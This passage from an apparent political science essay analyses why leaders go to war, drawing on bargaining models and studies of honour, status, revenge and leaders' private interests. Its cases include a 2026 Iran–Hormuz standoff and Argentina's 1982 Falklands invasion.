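A leader who expects to be killed anyway is harder to deter, even if his goals haven't changed. Suppose he values staying alive at 1 and closing the strait at 0.1, and he values the closure even if he dies, because it helps his cause. Before the war, he thinks he has a 95 percent chance of survival if he holds back. An enemy can deter him with any threat that would reduce that chance by more than ten percentage points. Now suppose the killings convince him that he has only a 5 percent chance of survival if he holds back. Certain death would lower his expected payoff by only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 he gains by closing the strait, so no threat to his life can deter him. If he thinks closing it would improve his chance of survival by forcing the enemy to stop the war, fear of death gives him another reason to close it.

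As the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s, a threat deters only if its target expects to be spared when he complies. In both the CSIS scenario and Bucy's, the leaders want to live, but the scenarios differ on whether the leaders think complying would save them. Shortly after the February strikes, a guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast doubted that Mojtaba Khamenei would rule for even 37 days, because the Israelis would probably try to assassinate him, and Khamenei himself could easily have reached the same conclusion.

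Bucy's leaders, like Lewis's, expect destruction whatever they do. But Lewis's leaders get this belief from scripture, while Bucy's get it from air strikes, and their enemies could in principle change it by sparing them. The two sources partly overlap. Bucy writes that true believers at the top of the regime had spent years at Friday prayers hearing paranoid predictions of an apocalyptic American attack. When the attack came, it seemed to prove the preachers right. According to *Foreign Affairs*, as quoted in Political Wire's *The Paradox of Iranian Power* (2026), Iran's rulers concluded from surviving the war and a nationwide uprising that their revolutionary ideology was keeping the regime afloat. They may be wrong, since the ideology also helped cause the confrontation they survived, and they can't observe how Iran would have fared without it.

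Bucy admits that working out how Iran's leaders decide is "often more art than science", and other explanations fit much of the same conduct. The killings replaced a cautious leader with more aggressive men, who might have taken greater risks even if they felt safe. The survivors also lost relatives and colleagues and may want revenge. If the leaders are wrong to expect death, that expectation should fade with each month they survive.

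Iran's conduct in the strait suggests that its leaders still have things to lose. Mohsen Rezaei, who told Khomeini in 1988 that the war with Iraq could not be won soon, is now secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. AGSI's *Mohsen Rezaei Explains Tehran's Strategy* translates parts of a television interview he gave on 6 September. He said that at most eight ships a day were passing through the strait, compared with 100 before the current war. He also said that Iranian forces hit most of the tankers that tried to slip through at night, but did not try to sink them because the spilled oil would cause trouble for Iran as well. He described new land routes for trade and a plan to raise shippers' insurance costs. He also drew on religion, reminding viewers that even the Prophet lost battles before Islam prevailed. Rezaei had an obvious interest in sounding calm and calculating,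 and he did not explain how long Iran's economy could support the strategy.

Rezaei also proposed an answer to the commitment problem. He said Iran did not trust the United States to keep an agreement, but it could reopen the strait and close it again if the Americans broke their word. He called this "a guarantee". A state that cared only about punishing its enemies would not need one. However, this guarantee does not assure the Americans that Iran will leave the strait open once it has what it wants.

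Iran and the United States had already signed a memorandum in June to end the war, and at the end of that month, after several days of strikes on each other, they agreed to stop attacking and resume talks, according to Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026). By 12 July Iran had declared the Strait of Hormuz closed and struck a Cyprus-flagged ship, and American forces were bombing Iran again, as Raufoglu reports in *US Launches Fresh Strikes On Iran After Tehran Closes Strait Of Hormuz*. Rezaei blames Donald Trump for denouncing the memorandum.

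In November Trump said new American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in the talks (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). That offers Iran's leaders some safety in return for restraint, which Bucy's account implies they lack. They had not accepted the offer by early December. Rezaei insisted that the strait would stay closed until the United States met Iran's demands, which Israel National News put at seven in *Iran challenges Trump over Hormuz, refuses to back down on seven demands* (2026). On 6 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the Americans had betrayed every negotiation partway through, but that Iran was still willing to talk. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported the next day that talks remained stalled, the American naval blockade was still in force and the two sides were still exchanging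 strikes.

Iran's refusal does not show that its leaders cannot be deterred. If they believe that the Americans attack during negotiations, Trump's statement would have done little to make them feel safer. They may also think that the blockade and the closed strait will hurt the United States before they ruin Iran. A better test would be a concession that the United States could not quickly reverse. If Iran's leaders eased their attacks on shipping in response, that would support Bucy's explanation. If they escalated anyway, revenge or religious conviction would become more plausible as a motive.

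## Honour, status and revenge as goals

A government with no religious or ideological mission can still want revenge. Leaders of every creed have also fought over insults and their country's rank among other countries. A thick theory that lists only wealth, security and power as goals can account for revenge, honour and status only when they serve one of those three, as they sometimes do.

### Wanting a reputation and wanting satisfaction

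Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, define status as an actor's position relative to a comparison group, usually in a ranking that determines who defers to whom. Ideas of honour vary more between cultures, but they generally involve keeping commitments, answering wrongs with force, and caring about being seen as honourable. Revenge means making someone suffer for harm they have caused.

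A leader may want honour, status or revenge for its own sake or for what it brings. A state known for not backing down in disputes can expect fewer challenges, so a government that takes no satisfaction in an enemy's suffering may still retaliate to deter the next attack. One way to distinguish revenge from deterrence is to ask whether the government would retaliate even if nobody could learn of it, or if it expected no future enemies. The secrecy test doesn't work for status, which exists only if others recognise it. A test for status is whether a leader gives up more for it than other states' deference is worth to him.

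In *The Past and Future of War*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow writes that in late 1918 Admiral Tirpitz and General Ludendorff opposed an armistice and wanted a last battle on German soil to uphold the country's honour, although they did not expect to win it. Germany had little left to deter anyone with, so this looks like honour pursued for its own sake, but the two men may have hoped that later German forces would inherit a reputation for fighting to the end.

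### Why rank is hard to bargain over

When one state rises in a ranking, another falls, but this does not by itself rule out a deal. Every mile of territory that A gains is also a mile that B loses, and states can still agree on how to divide territory. In the example where A has a 60 percent chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1, any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 keeps the peace. If the winner of a war also gained standing worth 0.5 and the loser lost as much, A would expect to gain 0.1 in standing from a war (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5), and B would expect to lose 0.1. The splits that keep the peace would then give A between 0.6 and 0.8, a range just as wide as before.

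A deal can become impossible if A would gain standing at the expense of states outside the bargain. Suppose B is a weak country with no standing to lose, and A has a 90 percent chance of beating it. If A wins, it overtakes some third state and gains standing worth 0.5. If it loses, its standing falls by the same amount. War is now worth 1.2 to A: 0.8 from the territory, after subtracting the harm from fighting, and 0.4 from standing. If only a victory will impress the other powers, B cannot offer that much even by handing over everything. This may be one reason why, by Lebow's count, dominant powers started 16 of their 21 wars against weak or declining states, though such states are also the easiest to conquer.

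Powell's lottery would not help in disputes over status, because winning a province by drawing lots would not make anyone think more highly of a state's army. Concessions over rank also create a commitment problem. A state that publicly accepts a lower position must expect others to demand deference in later disputes, much as the Finns expected Stalin to make further demands.

Some kinds of status are easier to share. As Dafoe and colleagues note, a large group can admit a new member with very little loss to the others. The great powers accepted Germany as one of them after 1870, and Japan after 1905. Lebow (2013) adds in *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests* that countries such as Canada and Brazil now claim standing on grounds other than military strength. With more rankings, more countries can believe they are near the top of one.

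### Counting motives since 1648

In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Lebow tried to measure how often states have fought for standing. Of about 150 interstate wars from 1648 to 2008, he listed the 94 that killed at least 1,000 people in combat and involved at least one dominant, great or rising power. He judged who had started each war and why, relying mainly on historians' accounts. Where historians seriously disagreed, he gave the war more than one motive.

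| Motive of those who started the war | Wars | Share of 94 wars | Share of 107 motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standing** | 62 | 66% | 58% |
| **Security** | 19 | 20% | 18% |
| **Revenge** | 11 | 12% | 10% |
| **Material interest** | 8 | 9% | 7% |
| **Other** | 7 | 7% | 7% |

Lebow says he classified wars in ways that worked against his own theory. He counted any war to preserve territory, independence or a regime as a war for security. He also gave security equal weight with standing in the First World War, although he thinks standing mattered more to German and Austrian leaders. Eric Moody, reviewing *Why Nations Fight* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, doubts that secondary sources can reveal leaders' motives centuries after their deaths. He also finds Lebow's decision not to test for statistical significance debatable. Lebow's reason is that he counted every relevant war rather than a sample.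 That is fair for a simple count, where misread motives are a bigger risk than chance.

The motive assigned to Japan's attack in 1941 depends on how far back the coder traces its causes. Lebow classifies it as a war for security, because the oil embargo had made Japan's leaders desperate. But he also says that there would have been no embargo if Japan had not invaded China in its drive to dominate Asia. If the coder goes back to that invasion, the war counts as one for standing. Lebow puts Hitler's wars of conquest under "other" because he thinks they defy rational explanation, but Hitler did have a goal, even if it was a strange one.

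Wars of revenge were almost always attempts to recover lost territory, so another coder might have classified them under security or material interest. But Lebow counts eight in which weak or declining states attacked great powers, and all eight failed to regain the territory, which suggests that more than land was at stake. Either the leaders badly misjudged their chances or they wanted to retaliate even if they were likely to lose.

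Lebow studied only wars that happened, just as Pape studied only suicide attacks that happened, so even a perfect count of motives would not show that the desire for standing causes wars. Lebow's results are evidence against a thick theory that lists only wealth and security as goals. They are much weaker evidence against thin rationality, and Lebow himself accepts that leaders who attack weak or declining states are choosing an easy way to gain standing.

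### Status deficits and vengeful publics

Studies can avoid part of this problem by comparing states that start conflicts with states that do not. Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, measured each country's status from its place in the network of diplomatic ties, where recognition by a high-status country counts for more. A country had a status deficit if it had less status than its power would lead it to expect. Because countries mostly compare themselves with their peers, he used an algorithm to sort them into communities. Countries with larger deficits were significantly more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes, and deficits within a country's own community mattered most.

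The effect may be small, and it doesn't necessarily mean that resentment causes wars. A revolutionary government, for example, may lose ambassadors and make enemies at the same time, which would give it both a status deficit and more conflicts.

Renshon also found that starting a conflict, and winning one, brought substantial gains in status over the next five and ten years. If so, a leader who fights for status may be choosing an effective way to gain it. Lebow believes that since the Second World War, starting a successful war has no longer raised a state's standing. Both could be right if the gains Renshon found came mostly from wars before then.

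Revenge is harder to measure across countries, so Rachel Stein's *War and Revenge* (2015) used the death penalty as a sign of how strongly a public believes in retribution. Democracies that kept the death penalty were significantly more likely to start using force against other states than democracies that had abolished it. Stein argues that leaders of vengeful publics can win support for a war by presenting it as punishment, which does not require the leaders to want revenge themselves. The death penalty is a rough measure, though, because dangerous neighbours may lead a country both to punish criminals more harshly and to fight more often.

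### Paying to reject an unfair offer

Laboratory experiments can show more directly whether people will give up something they want in order to punish someone. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero. But according to *Know your neighbor*, a study of fairness and social context, responders typically reject offers of less than 20 percent, and proposers usually offer between 25 and 50 percent.

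Generous offers may be purely selfish, because a low offer risks rejection. Rejections are harder to explain as selfish. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* points out that a responder might reject an offer to get better ones later, but not if she is unlikely to meet the same proposer again.

Suppose a responder turns down $20 out of $100 but accepts $30. If her payoff is the money she receives, she has contradicted herself, since she prefers nothing to $20 here and would happily pick up $20 in the street. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed adding a term for fairness. When the other person gets more, her payoff becomes

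own share − k × (other's share − own share)

where k is how much she minds being behind. If k is 0.5, the offer of $20 is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60, or −10, which is worse than the 0 she gets by refusing. The offer of $30 is worth 30 − 0.5 × 40, or 10, so she accepts it. Money in the street leaves nobody ahead of her, so she picks it up. All three choices now fit one set of preferences.

If the term for unequal shares is right, this responder should also refuse anything below $25 out of $100, and anything below $250 out of $1,000. She should refuse $20 out of $100 just as firmly when a machine picks the split at random, because she ends up equally far behind. But in 1995 the psychologist Sally Blount found that people accepted lower offers from a random device than from a person who stood to gain. So people also want to punish someone who has treated them badly, and the term leaves that out.

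A sense of fairness can also close the bargaining range between states, and is most likely to do so when their strength is very unequal. When A has a 90 percent chance of winning, B expects to gain nothing from a war, and a B that cares only about territory would accept any share. If B instead minds an unfair settlement as much as this responder does, but does not feel the same shame about losing a battle, it insists on at least 0.25 of the territory. A insists on at least 0.8, so their demands exceed the whole territory and they fight. When A's chance is only 60 percent, the same B insists on 0.4, rather than the 0.3 it would accept if it cared only about territory, and a deal is still possible.

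### Experienced leaders in the same game

Political scientists have often assumed that experience makes leaders more calculating than the students in most experiments. LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, tested this on 102 American policy and business elites with an average of 21 years' experience. Sixty-seven had held senior government positions, some in Congress, the State Department or the Treasury. Most of the others were company strategists. The elites and 132 college students each bargained with an anonymous member of their own group over how to divide a $100 lottery prize. Everyone made one offer and named the smallest offer they would accept.

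On average, the elites offered $43 and refused anything below $31, while the students offered $39 and refused anything below $25. The elites were also more patient and better at thinking several steps ahead, but people with those traits tended to accept lower offers, so the traits cannot explain the elites' higher demands. Elites with longer careers demanded more. They were also older, but LeVeck and colleagues found no strong link between age and demands among 1,007 people recruited online, which suggests experience matters more than age.

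Experienced leaders are less selfish than students in the sense that they will give up more money to avoid an unfair deal. They may not be kinder, because a high minimum can come from pride or spite as well as from a belief in equal shares, and a selfish proposer who expects proud opponents will offer more. A chance at $100 may also mean little to a former member of Congress, although the researchers found no effect of income.

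A larger study found a smaller difference. In *How Do Politicians Bargain?*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2023) asked 1,100 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States to divide 1,000 imaginary euros, dollars or francs. The politicians offered 54 percent on average, more than ordinary people usually do, but the least they would accept was about 25 to 30 percent, similar to other people's minimum. The minimum is the more useful number because offering imaginary money costs nothing. Together, the two studies give only modest support to the idea that leaders are less selfish than students, and none to the idea that they are more selfish.

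The politicians also offered members and supporters of their own party 8.5 percentage points more than they offered people from opposing parties, and demanded 7.5 points less from their own side. A leader's sense of a fair deal may therefore depend on who is offering it, so the smallest offer a leader would accept from colleagues could be less than they would accept from an enemy.

### Retribution measured apart from usefulness

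People who support retaliation may want to punish the enemy, prevent further attacks, or both. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* (Hirschberger, Pyszczynski and Ein-Dor, 2015) measured these two motives separately among 209 students in Israel. The students read that a missile attack from Gaza on the Israeli town of Sderot had either killed many people or only damaged buildings. They then rated statements about retribution (for example, that striking Gaza would avenge dead Israelis) and usefulness (for example, that it would reduce missile fire or restore deterrence).

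Beforehand, half the students had written about their own death and the others about severe pain. The researchers expected thoughts of death to make people want a just world in which the guilty suffer. When the attack had killed many people, students who had written about death agreed more with the statements about retribution, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but did not agree more that a strike would be useful. When the attack had killed nobody, writing about death made no difference to their views on retribution or on the usefulness of a strike.

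This shows that the desire for retribution can grow without any change in what people expect violence to achieve, but not that retribution was the main reason for supporting a strike. A separate group of 205 students who filled in the questionnaire agreed more with the statements about usefulness (an average of 4.96 on a seven-point scale) than with those about retribution (4.06).

In a second experiment, researchers asked 112 students about a preventive strike on Iran's nuclear facilities. Students who said they generally cared about justice and getting even were more likely to support a strike. Those who said they generally weighed costs and benefits were neither more nor less likely to support one, but the researchers did not ask whether they expected a strike to work. A person who always weighs costs and benefits will support a strike if he expects it to succeed and oppose it if he does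 not. Thinking about death did not directly change support.

Hirschberger and colleagues describe an earlier study that comes closer to changing the odds of success, the test that separates Weber's two kinds of action. Israeli Jews and South Koreans read about violent attacks on their own people, and some also read military experts' opinion that a counter-attack would achieve nothing. Those who had thought about death became more supportive of retaliation even after reading that opinion. If they believed the experts, they wanted retaliation for its own sake, though they were only answering a questionnaire.

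### What a modeller must know beforehand

A model can include honour, status or revenge as easily as territory, but its prediction depends on how much weight they get. In the example where A has a 90 percent chance of winning, the two sides fight if k is 0.5. They can reach a deal if k is 0.1, because B will then accept about 8 percent of the territory. An analyst can therefore use the model to predict a war only by estimating k beforehand, rather than inferring it from the fact that war broke out.

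The modeller also has to know whose opinion the leader cares about, since a concession that shames him before his generals may go unnoticed abroad. The modeller must also know what the leader regards as an insult or a fair share, and whether an apology, an equal loss, the enemy's ruin or something else would settle the matter. Finally, it matters whether the leader wants a reputation to deter others or for its own sake, because a treaty that guarantees his safety should make him less willing to fight only if he wants the reputation for deterrence.

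How much leaders care about fairness or honour can partly be estimated in advance. *Fair is Fair* (2015) starts from evidence that some people care about fairness more than others, and combines a bargaining experiment with archival research on British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars. In *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (2012), Dafoe observed that little systematic research had examined how concern for a reputation for resolve affects conflict. In *Honor and War* (2016), he and Devin Caughey compared American presidents raised in the South, where psychologists had documented a strong culture of honour, with those raised elsewhere. They found that international disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

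Where a president grew up is known before a crisis begins, so Dafoe and Caughey could not adjust the goal they attributed to him to fit the result. But the comparison rests on a small number of presidents, and we cannot tell from a president's upbringing why he wants to look tough. The Southern presidents' higher rate of victory suggests that a reputation for resolve, or the determination behind it, was useful to them, but they may have wanted the reputation even if it had not been useful.

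## Leaders whose interests differ from their country's

A president who fights to look tough uses his country's soldiers to get something that may matter only to him. Fearon set aside the possibility that leaders choose war because other people suffer the harm. If such leaders are common, many wars that look irrational for a state may have been rational for the leader who ordered them.

### Gambling for resurrection

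Suppose a country is losing a dispute and can either settle or go to war. If it settles, it loses 10. If it fights, it has a 20 percent chance of gaining 20 and an 80 percent chance of losing 50, which is an average loss of 36 (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 50 = −36). The country should settle. But suppose its ruler cares only about staying in power, and his generals will overthrow him unless he wins. Settling gives him no chance of keeping office and war gives him a 20 percent chance, so he fights, even though his country loses 26 more on average than if he had settled. He is thinly rational, but an observer who treated the state as a unitary actor would have to conclude that it had miscalculated or valued war for its own sake.

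The ruler would settle if settling gave him a better than 20 percent chance of keeping office. His choice also depends on what happens to him if he loses office. Suppose staying in office is worth 1 to him, a quiet retirement 0 and prison −1, and that settling would remove him from office. If he can retire after a settlement but will go to prison after a defeat, war is worth 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, so he settles. If he will go to prison in both cases, settling is worth −1, which is worse than war, so he fights. The threat of prison after a defeat deters him from fighting only if settling would keep him out of prison.

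Downs and Rocke (1994) argue in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* that voters know far less than a head of government about a war's prospects, so they have to judge him largely by the result. The threat of dismissal discourages him from starting a reckless war, but once a war is going badly, it gives him a reason to carry on. Political scientists call continuing a war for this reason "gambling for resurrection", a phrase economists also use for failing banks that take wild risks with their depositors' money.

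In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) show that rulers may gamble even when no one has private information. In their model, a ruler needs the support of a majority, and each supporter is more likely to back him the better the dispute turns out. If there are 101 officers, for example, each might back him with a probability equal to the share of the disputed territory he gets. If he is sure to get 40 percent, he has only about a 2 percent chance of a majority. An even gamble between 30 and 50 percent raises that to about 25 percent, because he has an even chance of getting half the territory and, if he does, an even chance of surviving. A ruler who is sure of 60 percent has the opposite incentive, because his chance of a majority is already about 98 percent and an even gamble between 50 and 70 percent would reduce it to about 75 percent.

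Fearon doubted that many leaders like risk enough to rule out a settlement. The rulers in Goemans and Fey's model have no taste for risk, and seek it only when they are losing. Their example is Germany's decision in January 1917 to let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning. Germany's leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, but they were desperate for a peace good enough to save them at home. The case is less clear than the model because Germany itself was also in trouble. The British blockade was starving its cities, and German admirals promised that submarines would force Britain to give in within months, so a patriot with no fear for his job might have taken the same risk.

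### What happens to leaders who lose

Goemans developed the argument about punishment in *War and Punishment* (2000), using statistics and the history of Germany, Britain, France and Russia in the First World War. He expected rulers of partly repressive regimes, such as imperial Germany, to take the most dangerous gambles. A harsh dictator can often crush his opponents after a modest defeat, and a democratic leader who loses office usually faces no further punishment. A ruler in between may face exile, prison or death even after a small defeat, so he has little more to lose from a disastrous one.

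Later research clarified the role of punishment. In 2003 Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans found that, among leaders since 1919, those at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis, which went against the simple version of the theory. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) they found that leaders at high risk of removal by force, such as a coup, were more likely to start conflicts, while those at high risk of losing office by regular means, such as an election, were less likely to. Most leaders removed by force end up in exile, in prison or dead, but few of those who leave by regular means do.

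A threatened ruler can also benefit from a war without winning it, for example by sending a disloyal general to the front. But rulers who fear a coup often govern countries with violent politics and hostile neighbours, and statistical controls may not fully separate the effect of that fear from the effect of those conditions.

### Leaders who take more of the gains than of the losses

When a ruler escapes most of the costs of war, the bargaining range narrows, but that alone does not eliminate it. If both rulers feel only a tenth of the costs, the range in the earlier example shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.59–0.61.

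Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* shows that a ruler's political bias can rule out any peace deal. It defines this bias as the ruler's share of what the country would gain from war, divided by his share of what it has at risk. An unbiased ruler has a bias of 1. A ruler who would keep 3 percent of the spoils but owns only 1 percent of the country's wealth has a bias of 3. The spoils can include personal power or fame.

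Suppose countries A and B each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10, and the loser also gives 20 to the winner. Each country can expect to gain 10 and lose 20, so neither wants to fight. But if B's ruler has a bias of 3, receiving 3 percent of his country's gains and bearing 1 percent of its losses, he expects to gain 0.3 and lose 0.2, so he wants war. A can prevent it by paying B 3.4, because the ruler's 3 percent share of that payment is more than the 0.1 he expects to net from fighting. An unbiased ruler of A would pay up to 10 to avoid the war.

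If A's ruler instead has a bias of 1.8, he still does not want a war, since he expects to gain 0.18 and lose 0.2, but he will pay no more than 2 to prevent one. B's ruler wants more than that, so they fight. Both rulers know the odds and could have kept a treaty, so neither private information nor a commitment problem caused the war.

A biased leader can benefit his country's citizens. B would have received nothing from A with an unbiased ruler, but its aggressive ruler could extract at least 3.3 without a war. Jackson and Morelli find that when countries can make such payments, at least one of them will choose a biased leader. But the citizens choose their leader before they know how strong their opponent will be, so he may take them into a war they did not want.

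Generals may be biased towards war because it can bring them power and promotion. Sekeris (2010) found that between 1975 and 2001, international conflict was more likely where the head of state or the defence minister was a military officer. This is consistent with such a bias, but countries that expect conflict may also be more willing to put officers in charge.

### Whom a leader has to satisfy

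Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues gave a more general account of leaders' incentives in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They define the selectorate as everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy but perhaps a dozen commanders in a military regime.

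How a leader buys support depends on the size of the coalition he needs to stay in power. Suppose a ruler can either give 100 million dollars to his backers or spend it on winning a war, and victory would be worth 1,000 dollars to every citizen. If he needs only ten backers, each could get 10 million dollars and would prefer the money, but if he needs a million, each could get only 100 dollars and would prefer the victory. A ruler with a small coalition can therefore lose a war and stay in power if he keeps paying his backers. A leader with a large coalition should avoid wars he may lose and try harder in those he fights.

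The evidence on leaders' fates contradicts part of this. Alexandre Debs and Goemans reported in 2010 that the result of a war has relatively little effect on how long democratic leaders stay in office and more effect on how long other leaders do. They argue instead that democratic leaders are cautious because losing office does them little harm, which leaves them freer to make concessions. Both theories predict that democracies will seldom fight each other, but they differ on what happens to defeated leaders, and the evidence on that favours Debs and Goemans.

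### Governments made up of rival offices

Even a ruler with clear goals has to work with ministers and services that have their own. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that a government's action often results from bargaining among officials and may be something none of them would have chosen. An official's goals depend heavily on the office he holds. Allison believed, for example, that a quarrel between the CIA and the air force over whose pilots should fly over Cuba had helped delay the discovery of the Soviet missiles.

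Arrow proved that people with consistent individual preferences can have inconsistent preferences as a group. When they do, the person who runs the meeting has great power over the result. In the imagined Japanese cabinet of 1941, a chairman who wants conciliation can hold the vote between north and south first. North wins, and conciliation then beats it. If he starts with north against conciliation instead, conciliation wins but then loses to south. Because the decision depends on the order of the votes, a rival could not infer Japan's preferences from it.

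The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no such cycles if the options lie along a line, say from peaceful to warlike, and each member prefers options closer to his own favourite. The middle member's favourite then wins, unless someone offers him something in return for his vote.

### Who wanted the Falklands

Argentina has claimed the Falkland Islands since Britain took them in 1833. On 2 April 1982 its military junta seized them. The junta's members were Admiral Jorge Anaya, the air force commander Basilio Lami Dozo, and General Leopoldo Galtieri, who was also president. A British task force recaptured the islands by 14 June. About 900 people died in the war. Galtieri lost power within days of the defeat, and a military court later sentenced all three men to prison for their conduct of the war.

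*Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino, 2019) gives evidence against treating Argentina's 1982 invasion as a diversionary war, in which a government starts a conflict abroad to distract people from trouble at home. Scholars have often used the invasion as the model case of such a war. Inflation was above 100 percent, and a large demonstration against the junta took place three days before the landing. But according to sworn testimony that Argentina declassified in 2012, the junta formally decided to invade on 5 January, and naval commanders dated the choice to late December, when Galtieri had just become president and faced no unrest. The junta prepared no propaganda campaign, and the economy minister learned of the landing only afterward. In December 1978, near the height of its popularity, an earlier junta had sent a force to seize islands disputed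 with Chile, but the force turned back because of a storm.

The officers testified after a defeat, when they had good reason to deny selfish motives. The early date is weaker evidence than the lack of any plan to exploit the invasion at home, because in January they could have foreseen that a bad economy would cause protests. Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, also found surprisingly little support for the diversionary account, although the Falklands should have been an easy case for it.

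Galtieri may still have had a private motive. Schenoni and colleagues cite historians who believe that he accepted the invasion plan in exchange for the navy's support for his presidency. The navy had proposed an invasion in 1978, but the other two members of the junta voted against it. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state who tried to mediate in 1982, described the invasion in *Time* as a navy project that the air force and, to a lesser degree, the army were unenthusiastic about. This fits Allison's account, and it also fits selectorate theory because the people Galtieri had to satisfy were officers rather than the crowds in the street. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen (2001), in *The Origins of the South Atlantic War*, call the armed services the junta's true "constituency".

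### Did the junta expect a fight?

The landing was not a desperate gamble if the junta expected Britain to accept the invasion. Galtieri told the journalist Oriana Fallaci during the war that he had judged a British military response "totally improbable" (*Entrevista de la periodista italiana Oriana Fallaci al general Leopoldo Fortunato Galtieri*, 1982). The foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, said afterwards that "the invasion was meant only to force negotiations", in an interview reported by MercoPress (*Falklands War a mistake bombing raid reversed withdrawal decision*, 2007). Both men had reason to make the decision look less reckless, so the planning is better evidence. In *The Year of the Malvinas*, the officer Anaya ordered to prepare the landing recalls that he was told not to plan a defence of the islands, because his superiors did not expect a British military reaction.

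Schenoni and colleagues disagree. They count at least six intelligence reports between 1979 and 1981 that warned of a sizable British response, and the planners told their commanders to prepare for one. A staff paper of 23 March listed six possible British reactions, from none to a major task force. Schenoni and colleagues also quote Anaya's testimony that "we could never win a war against Great Britain" and Lami Dozo's question, "How could we even think of a military confrontation?" They conclude that the junta knowingly risked a war it would lose because Argentina's long decline had made its officers willing to take risks to recover what they thought the country had lost.

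The reports show what the junta had been told, which may differ from what it believed. Lami Dozo's question could equally have come from a man who had never expected a confrontation. If the three men knew that Britain would fight and win, it is also hard to see why they brought the landing forward from 15 May, when winter would soon have hampered the British fleet. Schenoni and colleagues answer that a clash over the island of South Georgia made the junta fear that more British ships were coming. That explains the haste, but it also suggests that the junta hoped to take the islands without a fight. Most likely, its members knew that Britain might attack but gave that possibility too little weight.

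Gambling for resurrection explains the following month better. By early April the junta knew that the fleet was sailing and that the United States would side with Britain, yet it rejected at least four proposals that could have prevented the fighting. A US State Department cable of 22 April 1982 reported a well-informed Argentine politician's view that Galtieri's government would fall unless it obtained a firm commitment from Britain. Galtieri told Haig that his government "has to look good too". If withdrawal meant losing power, it was in the junta's interest, but not the conscripts', to fight for even a small chance of holding the islands.

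Costa Méndez's interview is evidence for the opposite view. He claimed that Galtieri had decided on 30 April to withdraw and would have announced it on 2 May, but changed his mind when British aircraft bombed the islands' airport on 1 May. If so, Galtieri was willing to risk his office for peace, and perhaps honour or anger stopped him. But Costa Méndez had an obvious interest in blaming the British raid.

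### Finding a private motive after the fact

Fravel describes the findings of two decades of statistical research on domestic unrest and conflict abroad as mixed and often contradictory. One possible reason is that foreign governments notice when a ruler needs a conflict and avoid giving him a pretext. Unrest would then make him more eager for war without producing more wars. Like the selection argument about deterrence, this explanation is plausible, but researchers can use it to excuse any failed prediction unless they have independent evidence for it.

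A private motive is also easy to invent. Almost every war helps somebody in the government that starts it, so an analyst who cannot see what the country gained can usually find a minister who gained something. The claim that Argentina's junta invaded the Falklands to distract from unrest at home seemed convincing for decades largely because a demonstration happened to take place three days before the landing. To test such a claim, a researcher has to use evidence from before the decision to establish who could have removed the leader, what those people wanted, and what the leader thought they would do if he made peace. For Galtieri, this means finding out what he promised the navy in December 1981, because his fall in June 1982 cannot show that he feared losing power when he ordered the invasion.

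## Threats and the pretence of irrationality

According to Costa Méndez, the junta seized the Falklands to force Britain to negotiate. If so, the landing was an act of compellence, which means using threats or harm to make an adversary act or give way. Like deterrence, compellence depends on what the adversary expects, and the adversary may expect worse from a leader who seems unhinged. A leader may therefore have good reasons to appear irrational.

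### Wanting the prize or wanting submission

Coercion is usually a means to some other end. Suppose a province is worth 1 to a ruler, and he loses 0.1 by threatening his neighbour. Extorting the province gains him 0.9 and receiving it as a gift gains him 1, so he accepts the gift if the neighbour offers it. A second ruler also enjoys making others submit, and values this at 0.3. Extortion gains him 1.2, so he turns down the gift and makes the threat. Once he has the province, he looks for something else to demand, even something worthless, because he values each submission more than the 0.1 he loses by making a threat. Both rulers are thinly rational, but the first stops making threats once nothing he still wants is worth more than 0.1 to him.

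If a ruler keeps making demands after the other side has met them, that is some evidence that he wants to dominate. But a ruler who wants only land may also ask for more after an easy success, because he has learned that his neighbour gives in. It is more revealing if he refuses what he asked for. In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. A week later Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, brought him an agreement to hand it over, and Hitler replied that this was no longer enough. So he wanted more than the Sudetenland, though not necessarily submission for its own sake. He had told his generals in May that he meant to destroy Czechoslovakia, which stood in the way of his plans further east.

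### The advantage of seeming unable to back down

Schelling argued in 1960 that being rational can be a handicap in a conflict. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window will beat any opponent who wants to live, because the opponent knows that the driver can no longer swerve. A driver with a reputation for not caring whether he dies has the same advantage but can still swerve.

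Suppose a government faces a threat and does not know whether the challenger is bluffing. These are the government's payoffs:

| | Challenger is bluffing | Challenger will not yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Government yields** | −1 | −1 |
| **Government stands firm** | 1 | −10 |

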